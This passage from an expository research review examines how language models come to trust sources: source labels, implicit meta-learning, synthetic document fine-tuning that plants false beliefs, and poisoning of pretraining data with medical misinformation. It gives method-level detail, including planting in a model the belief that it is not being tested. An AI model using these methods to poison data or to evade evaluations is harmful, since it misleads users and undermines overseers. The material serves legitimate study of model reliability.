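A model that gave a probability of 75 per cent to the encyclopedia's date would have a loss of 1.11 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and training would push it back towards the forum's date.

Now suppose each sentence has "Encyclopedia" or "Forum" in front of it. The model can learn to predict 1895 after one label and 1905 after the other, and its loss can fall to zero. Its predictions and loss would be the same if the forum had the correct date. Real text has many such cues in its headings, style and spelling, so prediction rewards a model for tracking who says what, but does not by itself reward tracking who is right.

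True claims might still have an indirect advantage. The bridge's opening date affects other text, such as reports of its centenary and biographies of its engineer. If the bridge opened in 1895, the encyclopedia's date helps to predict that text and the forum's date doesn't. But this advantage comes from consistency with other documents, so a false claim might have it too if enough other false text agrees with it.

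In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In some runs the errors were random, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem applied the same false rule.

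A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution half the probability. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave it 59 per cent when the errors were random. When the errors followed a consistent rule, models of every size gave the correct solution slightly less than half, which Krestnikov attributes to the false solutions being shorter. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same difference between random and consistent errors. He also changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, and models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals. In a separate experiment, models somewhat preferred the truth to one false rule, and he has no tested explanation for this.

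Scattered errors are also weaker because they split the probability given to wrong answers. If the wrong solutions come in four equally common versions, a model that copies frequencies will give 50 per cent to the correct solution and 12.5 per cent to each of the others. The correct solution is then the most likely single answer, even though the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov mistook some of this effect for such a preference in an earlier version of his paper, and has withdrawn those claims. The effect still helps someone who only wants the model's best answer. When the 86-million-weight models had to write out solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8 per cent right, and those trained with the consistent false rules got 35.5 per cent.

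So a model may ignore mistakes that differ from person to person, but find it much harder to filter out one that a hundred people repeat. Giving weight to agreement is reasonable when witnesses are independent, but people who repeat the same mistake have often copied it from one another.

### How often a claim appears

The frequency of false claims matters a lot when they agree with one another. In Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the training solutions were false, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent were false.

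A model trained on ordinary text may not even count how often a claim is made. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, examined four open models, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion weights. The models' training text was public, so Kang and Choi could count how many documents mentioned both the subject of a fact and each possible answer. They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is".

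GPT-J completed a sentence about who owns Bell Labs with "Google" instead of the right answer, Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. Presumably few of the 5,167 claimed that Google owned Bell Labs, so this is a cruder error than believing what most sources say. In 38 per cent of its mistakes overall, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For the rarest facts, the figure was 95 per cent.

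Counting works fairly well on average. Given a list of suitable answers, one rule picked the word that shared the most documents with the subject. It got about 60 per cent of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did with the same list. Larger models and fine-tuning raised the scores, but rare facts remained harder than common ones. Kang and Choi saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to estimate the frequencies from text other than OpenAI's training data.

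Those models are several generations old, but later work suggests that the problem isn't only that they were small. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu attribute models' difficulty learning new facts from a small amount of fine-tuning text to the same tendency. The models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them.

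Training leaves models with some sense of which kinds of source are credible. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models prompts containing conflicting claims. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, though repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference.

### Source weighing by engineers

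Engineers can alter what a model learns about the bridge without changing the loss function. If they include the encyclopedia's sentence nine times, the best prediction gives 1895 a probability of 75 per cent. If they delete the forum, that rises to 100 per cent. Developers do both on a large scale when they filter web pages and decide how much text to take from each kind of source.

For example, the developers of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text, had a large language model grade 410,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much simpler program to imitate the grades and kept only pages that the program scored at 3 or above (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025, *Beyond URLs*). Other developers use simple word statistics to select pages that resemble Wikipedia (Gao, Wettig et al., 2025, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*).

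Removing duplicates partly solves the problem of the ten copied websites. It removes near-identical copies, but probably not a claim that ten writers have put into their own words.

This is a rough kind of source weighing. A clear, well-organised page could score highly for educational value even if it had the wrong date for the bridge. The grade also applies to a whole page, whereas a source such as a company's press office may be reliable on one subject and not on another. People and their software make the decision before the model sees anything, which supports the critics' claim about agency. The model also gets little practice in telling good sources from bad, since many of the worst have been removed.

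### Learning to trust a tag

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn for itself that one source was more reliable, and then absorb more from that source. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open pretrained model with 2.8 billion weights, and a set of 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases, random strings such as "xyz".

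The fine-tuning text contained definitions and question-answer pairs. A definition linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. A question-answer pair gave a fact about the alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with a tag, a string of six random characters that represented its source. Because the tags were random, the model could not have learned during pretraining which ones were reliable.

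In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag were always right. If one of them defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were always wrong, so the model might read that abc was Socrates and read elsewhere that abc had lived in the United Kingdom. The definitions and questions were separate documents, and the model never had both in its prompt, so it could connect them only through its weights.

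In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. This stage contained no questions, so nothing in it showed which definitions were right, and treating the tags differently did not lower the loss. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered more questions correctly about those whose definitions had the reliable tag.

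The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, so the result doesn't depend on a particular string. Judging by its training loss, the model learned to predict both kinds of definition almost equally well, but it used one kind more when answering questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it was implicit because nobody had designed the training to produce it. Some AI methods deliberately search for weights from which later training will work well, but in this experiment ordinary gradient descent produced such weights.

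The experiment is close to the test with two invented newspapers, in which a model has to use their records to settle a new disagreement. Assigning the tags at random serves the same purpose as swapping the newspapers' dates. However, the experiment never paired the two tags with conflicting definitions of the same alias. It therefore shows that a model can learn more from a source with a good record, but not that the model would believe that source over another when the two disagree.

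A source that is always wrong is also unusual. The model could have learned that the unreliable tag meant "is not", and so followed an instruction rather than distrusted a source. The researchers considered this possibility and trained a model on new definitions that used the words "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when asked for the person's name, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. So the meaning of the tags may explain part of the result, but not all of it.

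The researchers also varied how well each tag predicted whether a definition was right. When the tags carried no information, the model ignored them and relied on whether the first-stage definitions fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, it relied on them more than on the fit. It learned false definitions with the usually reliable tag better than true ones with the usually unreliable tag. People do something similar when they believe a respected newspaper's mistake. Trusting a source with a good record is often sensible, but here the training answers were better evidence, because they showed which definitions were true.

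### Why it might happen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is about whether the gradients of two documents are aligned, meaning that a step that improves the model's predictions on one also tends to improve them on the other. Learning that xyz is Cleopatra makes it easier to predict that xyz was a queen, but learning that abc is Socrates makes it harder to predict that abc lived in the United Kingdom, so aligning the gradients of the second pair of documents would do more harm.

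On the gradient-alignment hypothesis, the first stage moves the weights to a place where the gradients from definitions with the reliable tag align better with the gradients from their questions. When the model later trains on a new definition with that tag, the same step also shifts its answers about the new alias. Training might settle in such a place because gradient descent on small batches of text is known to have a slight tendency to end up where the gradients of different batches agree.

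The researchers measured the alignment for the new aliases before training the model on them, and it was higher for the reliable tag. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly vanished when each training step used all the data. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but larger batches also made the model worse at everything, so the batch-size finding is hard to interpret.

The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways in its weights. During the first stage, looking up a definition with the reliable tag helps it answer questions, and looking up one with the other tag doesn't, so it learns to use the reliable ones more. It then stores new definitions with the reliable tag in the same way as the old ones, so it looks them up too.

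The researchers trained a probe to identify which tag had introduced an alias, using the model's internal activity as it answered a question about that alias. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the method can work, but it failed with the standard definitions. This failure makes it unlikely that the model recalls the tag when it answers and uses it to decide whether to believe the definition. The model could still be drawing only on what it had stored from the reliable tag, without keeping a record of which tag that was.

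Neither explanation is settled, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The effect is small. It appeared in models from several families, in a tiny model trained from scratch and in a network that classified images of digits, so it isn't peculiar to Pythia. But all of these experiments used toy data. Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable only at a billion weights and grew with size, so it might be stronger in today's much larger models, though that is an extrapolation.

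The effect also depended on word order, and generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, after the alias. This is related to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. The order of the words in a definition would make little difference to a human reader who trusted the dictionary.

The most awkward result involves a third tag, which appeared only in the second stage. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases introduced by this unknown tag than on those introduced by the reliable one. They don't know why, and when they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on aliases from the reliable tag. Taken at face value, the two-stage result means that the model had learned to discount a bad source but not to trust a good one more than an unknown one. Discounting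 the bad source fits Thomas Reid's view that people should believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to.

### Labelling documents with their sources

A model usually has to guess a document's source from the text, but developers often know the web address and can include it. Gao and colleagues describe the lack of such labels as a weakness of standard training. They write that people adjust to where a text comes from, while "LMs process all content as equivalent samples".

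Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found an early sign that labels might help. In *Physics of Language Models*, they measured how many facts a model can store by training models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in both cases. Adding one special token to the start of every useful document raised this to half as much.

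Nobody told the models what the token meant, but they learned from the text that documents carrying it were useful to remember. These documents were useful because the same people came up in them repeatedly, whether or not the biographies were true. A conspiracy theory that appeared on thousands of pages would be useful in the same way.

Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web text by putting each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. They left the labels out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for a model trained normally. The normal model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled model's score. They had the resources to run each experiment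 only once, but the gain also appeared with other model sizes and other collections of text.

Replacing every domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the gain didn't depend on recognising the names and doesn't show that the model had learned to trust Wikipedia. Labels that gave a document's topic, with no information about who wrote it, were almost as good. The labels seem to help mainly by grouping similar documents together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give priority to useful groups, or may just organise what it learns better without knowing which groups are good. Their experiments don't show which is right. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but 80 billion extra tokens of ordinary training raised it nearly as much.

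The labels had a clearer effect when the researchers used them in questions. With the same weights, the model scored 54.7 per cent on a test of common sense without a label, 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9 per cent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The model in the bridge example behaves the same way once it has learned both the encyclopedia's account and the forum's. The model could therefore answer better than it normally did, but training hadn't made the better source its default.

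Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of label on a model of similar size. With full web addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match its performance on 100 billion tokens without them. Part of an address often summarises the page, which makes the text easier to predict regardless of trust. Detailed quality scores gave a similar speed-up, but the same scores rounded to three levels gave none when placed before the text. If models gained mainly by learning to trust better documents, even a rough grade should have helped a little. However, the worst pages had already been removed, which may have reduced the effect.

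Rounded scores did help when they came after the text, so that the model had to predict them from what it had just read. This in effect trained the model to grade pages, at least by the standards of the program that produced the scores. The gain was modest, with the model reaching the same result on about a fifth fewer tokens.

A model trained with labels can also come to rely on them too much. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages with known rules and found that models trained with them were worse at working out the hidden context of a text from a short prompt. This matters for weighing sources because people often paste in a few sentences without saying where they found them.

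In *Source-aware training enables knowledge attribution in language models* (2024), Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues instead trained a model to cite the document behind an answer. They did this by attaching an identifying code to each document in a short stage after pretraining. This addresses the failure seen in the sleeper effect. A citation lets a user check the source, but the model could cite a bad document as readily as a good one.

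By 2026, developers were using source labels to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion of its weights for each token. To make training more efficient, its developers began each pretraining document with a line giving its content type, language, domain and source. This shows that labelling is practical at full scale, but measuring its effect on trust would require a matching model trained without labels, and sources of known reliability.

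*MAPLE* (2026) trained 33 matching models from scratch on news articles, with and without the web address, country and continent, using 41.9 billion tokens for each. It also varied whether the models received these labels with the question, which separates what they learned in training from the effect of seeing the labels with the question. But it studied local knowledge, such as how the right answer depends on the country, and not which newspapers get things wrong.

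A realistic test would combine that design with the one Krasheninnikov and colleagues used, and give some of the newspapers a record of errors. They describe a trial on the kind of data real models train on as important future work. The effect may be weak, since making false documents look more credible has made little difference to what models come to believe when trained on them.

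## What does a model come to believe when it is trained on false documents?

Researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning to test whether a model resists false claims in its training text. One language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that present a false claim as true, and another model trains on them. In the experiments so far, models absorbed most of the plausible claims, even when the documents began with a warning that they were false. The models absorbed claims that contradicted basic science less readily.

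### Planting a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the fullest test of this kind. They used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
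- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, when it really weakens with the square.

For each claim, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, and wrote and revised the documents. This cost about $80 per claim.

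The main model they trained was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that was already a working assistant. They trained a separate copy on each claim, using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

### Signs of belief

One false claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that answers "450" when asked may only have memorised a reply. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true claims it has learned.

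To test whether the model would use the false claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

The trained models generally used their false claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. The training could also affect answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The claims also appeared in answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

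The results for events after the training data ended are the least informative, because Llama often favoured the false version before any extra training. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and falsely claimed that they hadn't happened.

In the second part of the test, the researchers challenged the trained models. When the models were told they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, their belief in it fell only slightly. The researchers also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions. The models often argued back and cited supporting details from the false world.

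Slocum and colleagues also tried two other ways of planting a claim. Editing the weights that seemed to store a fact worked poorly, often changing one consequence of the fact but not the others. Putting the claim in a persuasive prompt worked well until someone challenged the claim, and then the model often abandoned it.

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the trained models' belief in the false claims either. The researchers planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. In one case, the model noted that the common advice for cakes was 350°F but still settled on 450°F. It changed its position while reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time.

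Training in reasoning may give models little incentive to question what they firmly believe, though future training might change that. Larger models, up to 72 billion weights, believed the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

For the third part, the researchers trained a probe on general knowledge to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to the planted claims. It usually classified the false claim as true and the correct fact as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to find planted falsehoods, did better, and its results depended heavily on how plausible the claims were initially.

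### Experts, warnings and fakes

A critical reader would care who had written the documents. To test whether the source affected what the model came to believe, Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite them in several ways. One version named only real, well-known people and institutions, another used invented but believable ones, and a third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility. These changes made no clear difference.

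Replacing the documents' technical language with everyday language lowered the model's belief in the false claims somewhat. The drop was largest on a test in which the model read detailed technical accounts of the true and false worlds and chose the more likely one. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the loss of technical authority may not have caused the drop.

This result is compatible with implicit meta-learning, in which models learned more from a source that had been right before. Those models had seen the source's record in training, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only names and affiliations. Their documents also all agreed, so the model never had to choose between a respected university and an unknown blogger. The result shows that prestige adds little when thousands of documents make the same claim, but it leaves open what the model would do with one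 document from each side.

The researchers took poor documents and improved them in different respects. The originals contradicted one another, supported the claim vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents agree with the description of the false world helped a lot, as did making them support the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

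Rewording the same description many times was enough to teach the model to give the false answer when asked directly, but training on many different kinds of document was much better at getting it to use the claim elsewhere. Those documents all came from one description, so, like the ten copied websites in the bridge example, they did not independently support the claim.

Models usually came to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Adding more documents kept strengthening belief in the egregious claims. For the more plausible claims, a small set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set.

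Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

The model could understand the notices. When the researchers showed it the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. Even without a notice, the original Llama rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic. The trained model rated them as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than ordinary web pages.

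The training loss didn't require this. A model could have learned to predict 450°F after a warning and still answered 350°F everywhere else, just as it can learn separately the date an encyclopedia gives and the date a forum gives. It is unclear why the model didn't do this. Slocum and colleagues say that it either failed to use its judgement during training or recognised the falsehood and absorbed the claim anyway.

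The researchers did prevent belief by training the model on conversations instead of documents, and beginning each conversation by telling the model that the claim was false but that it must pretend the claim was true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They think the training changed how the model plays a role, but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document worked less well.

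So the other models may have been pretending too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that planted beliefs may be role-play or may depend on context, and that checking whether a model really holds one is about as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes. The best evidence against pretence comes from tests that challenged the models' answers. A model that the researchers had openly told to pretend gave the false answer to ordinary questions but often dropped it when asked to examine its reasoning, whereas the models trained on false documents mostly kept it.

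### What the model already knew

Prior knowledge was the biggest obstacle to instilling false beliefs. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when the researchers showed it a passage stating that law and asked what was wrong. A person who did this would seem to be confused or to be repeating a lesson they didn't accept.

The stricter probe could also tell most of the false claims from true ones. For this test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe on all but one of these topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe succeeded on the egregious false claims but failed on all the claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

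The probe may have detected a difference in wording rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal web text does. Still, the planted claims closest to what the model already expected were the hardest to distinguish from its real knowledge.

The researchers could partly predict which false claims Llama would come to believe. Before training, they measured how much probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in later belief on most of their tests. Llama's own ratings of a claim's plausibility were less predictive.

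A model's earlier training makes some claims harder to plant, so in that sense it compares new text with what it knows, as a good reader does. But this resistance applies to anything surprising, including truths, and a model's sense of what is plausible can be poor. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by giving models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, followed by surprising truths (such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) and common misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly on this test. Scores did not improve steadily during pretraining, and the models moved back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true.

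### The same claim in a prompt

A false claim affects a model differently when it appears in a prompt than when the model is trained on it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compared the two in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They did so because researchers who test AI systems for bad behaviour sometimes want a model to believe something false, such as that it isn't being tested, and fine-tuning a new copy for every claim is slow.

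The original model usually didn't accept a false claim in its prompt. In one set of tests on 80 claims, it went along with the claim in 30 per cent of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8 per cent. After a user objected twice, it held to the false claim in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations.

Its internal activity also differed. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into words, and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The average count was 0.534 just after the original model had read a false claim and 0.007 just after it had read a true one.

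The next test used models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim. The count was 0.006 when a model read the claim it had trained on, about the same as for a true claim, and 0.324 when it read false claims from the other models' training. Training had removed nearly all sign of falsehood for the claim the model had learned, but much less for the others.

When the claim and its source were both in context, the model could distinguish them, report where the claim came from and identify it as false. After training, however, it stated the claim as its own knowledge. This loss of the source resembles the sleeper effect in people.

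Slocum and colleagues got less clear-cut results, because their ordinary probe classed claims in a prompt as true, much as it did claims planted by training. But they had chosen the most convincing of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger mostly supplied a bare sentence. The two teams also used different models and tools. Both found that a claim in a prompt was much easier to dislodge than one planted by training.

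Sutradhar and Roger also tried to make prompts work as well as training. They fine-tuned one model on documents about many different claims, putting each document's claim in a marked part of the prompt, and then tested it with new claims. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 9 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 claims, it did so 86 per cent of the time. Training can therefore teach a model to treat an unsupported sentence in a prompt as established fact.

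They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. As they acknowledge, this trained the model to do well on their main measure of belief, so it may have learned not to mention the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. The lens provides some independent evidence, since the reward didn't depend on it and the sign of falsehood had nearly disappeared before this stage. But the earlier training had also lowered the count for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, so it may have made the model less sensitive to falsehood in general.

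Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning had a worse side effect of this sort. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari, which they had invented. The original model gave such inventions an average probability of under 1 per cent. Models that had each trained on thousands of documents confidently asserting a single false claim gave them an average of 34 per cent. These models still recognised real things and were only slightly more likely to think that famous fictions such as Hogwarts were real, but the training had made them more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real.

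### Would people do better?

One objection to these experiments is that they are unfair. At a normal reading speed, a person would need roughly 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, to read the 40,000 documents about one claim. Someone who spent that long reading textbooks, news reports and papers that all gave the same temperature for cakes would probably believe it, and if the documents really were independent, believing it would be more reasonable than doubting it.

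The objection explains why the models believed the plausible claims, but not why the warnings failed. A document that its author disowns in the first line is no evidence for its claim, however many copies there are, so a careful reader should hold the same opinion after reading all 40,000 as before. Retracted information and discounted messages can sway people too, but the sleeper effect was larger when the warning came after the message, and these warnings came first. A fair comparison would measure people's beliefs some weeks after they had read the same documents with the same warnings.

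Another version of the objection is that this fine-tuning is unlike normal training. It comes after the model has become an assistant, and it can damage the model. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes using the method at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. One of their models trailed off into gibberish in 2 to 10 per cent of its replies. Their documents could also be strange in ways a person would notice, and at one point the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times.

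Højmark and Scheurer's notes also qualify what Slocum and colleagues found about whether models use planted claims. In Højmark and Scheurer's experiments, models often recalled a planted claim when asked but didn't act on it in a task where it was relevant. By the standard used here, a claim that a model recites but never acts on is not a full belief. The difference may be that Slocum and colleagues chose tasks that bore on each claim, while Højmark and Scheurer's tasks were further from the training documents. Højmark and Scheurer got better results when they wrote documents closer to the task and left out the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had mixed in.

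The timing of the training may matter less than the objection implies. In a comment on the notes, another researcher reports training Nemotron 3 120B, an open model, on the documents before it was trained as an assistant. The finished model acted on the planted information and was as capable as one trained without it, though these results were still awaiting publication. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch, and in his main tests they were also susceptible to consistent falsehoods.

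### False material in pretraining data

In real pretraining, a false document is one among billions, and many others may contradict it. To test what a model learns in this situation, researchers have deliberately added false material to pretraining data, which they call data poisoning. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) did this with medical text, working with The Pile, a widely used training collection that includes medical papers from PubMed.

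In one experiment, researchers replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation from about 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent, according to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief in false documents began to appear at about the same number of tokens, but those documents made up half of the training text, a share tens of thousands of times larger.

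The effect was much smaller than in synthetic document fine-tuning, and a rise in harmful text doesn't show that the model believed the misinformation across different kinds of question. But this experiment seems fairer than the others, because the model had sound medical literature in the same training data and still became somewhat worse. Its scores on standard tests didn't change, as the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* points out, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

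The effects of false material can also survive the later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers planted biased text in pretraining data to make models favour one product over another, or one side of a factual comparison. The models still favoured the planted side after the usual training that turns them into assistants, including on questions that the researchers had kept out of the poisoned text. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that 0.1 per cent of the data in that work was poisoned.

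As a remedy, Alber and colleagues compared the model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. According to the clinical review, this check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful statements, and about one in five of the statements it flagged was a false alarm. The check relies on an outside source, as the fact-checkers did when they left the page, but it works only for claims that the database covers.

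## Do models weigh sources that they read in a prompt?

Models usually give a little weight to who made a claim in their prompt. They tend to believe a government office over a stranger, but they barely distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones, and repeating a claim can make up for a poor source. Many can judge a source or a statistic fairly well when asked, but make little use of that judgement when answering a different question. This matters most for chatbots that search the web.

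### Reliable and unreliable news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models give more weight to better sources. In each of about 670,000 trials, the researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told the model that a particular news site had given a figure, and asked what it thought now. The figure was either the true answer or a third, half, double or triple that number.

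The 132 sites were real, and their reliability scores combined several existing ratings of news outlets. The researchers chose equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sites at three levels of popularity. They attributed both true and false figures to each kind of site so that they could separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim.

They describe each trial with two quantities. If T is the true answer, P1 the model's first answer, C the site's claim and P2 the model's second answer, then:

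size of update = |P1 − P2|

improvement = |P1 − T| − |C − T|

Suppose the truth is 100, the model first answers 80, and the site claims 50. The model's answer is off by 20 and the claim is off by 50, so the improvement is 20 − 50 = −30, and the model would do better to ignore the claim. If it moves to 65 anyway, the size of its update is 15. If the site had claimed 100, the improvement would have been 20.

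Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of a model's updates and the reliability of the sites. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of its updates and the improvement available. Both range from −1 to 1. A model scores 0 if its updates are unrelated to reliability or truth.

No model scored above 0.06 for source discernment. The researchers also compared pairs of trials that had the same question and the same false or true figure but different sites. The models moved further towards the figure when it came from the more reliable site 51 or 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. This measure is a little harsh, since it counts a tie as half a success and the models kept their first answer in almost half of all trials, but the first measure also shows little discernment. Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, though both correlations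 were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

The four-year-olds who followed the more accurate of two speakers had just watched both speakers being right or wrong, while the models had to remember each site's record from training. So these scores don't show that the models are worse than the children at judging sources.

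Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. When models started with a wrong answer and changed it, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. However, a model that scores near zero is probably already resisting some of the wilder claims, because a model that always moved halfway to the claim would tend to score below zero. In the example above, such a model would go from 80 to 90 after reading 100, but from 80 to 190 after reading 300, so its largest updates would follow the worst claims.

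Newer and larger models were generally better at truth discernment, but not at source discernment. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22 while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had slightly better source discernment than their smaller versions, and the larger of two Qwen2.5 models had worse truth discernment than the smaller one. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect claims that conflict with its knowledge, whereas weighing a source requires knowledge of that source, which training may not supply.

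Models also made the best use of outside information on the sets of questions where their first answers were most accurate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that web search will fill the gaps in a model's knowledge, because models were worst at telling good claims from bad where they knew least.

### Institutions and individuals

Schuster and colleagues found a clearer preference among sources by using invented facts. They took descriptions of fictional people, buildings and events and changed one detail in each, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 conflicting pairs. A model read both versions as tables and chose between two answers. One prompt gave no source for the tables, while another attributed them to different sources, for example the civil registry of an invented town and a social media user with a random name.

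The researchers measured how far the sources changed the probability of each answer. If a model gives one date a probability of 50 per cent without sources and 60 per cent when that date comes from the registry, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. They presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual. All the models tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the finding about popular news sites. A named person's age, gender and academic title made little difference. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models still usually chose one of the other two.

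Real sources can have a large effect too. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story showed higher journalistic standards. Any consistent choice had to be based on the outlet's name. The larger models had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences mostly agreed about which outlets were better.

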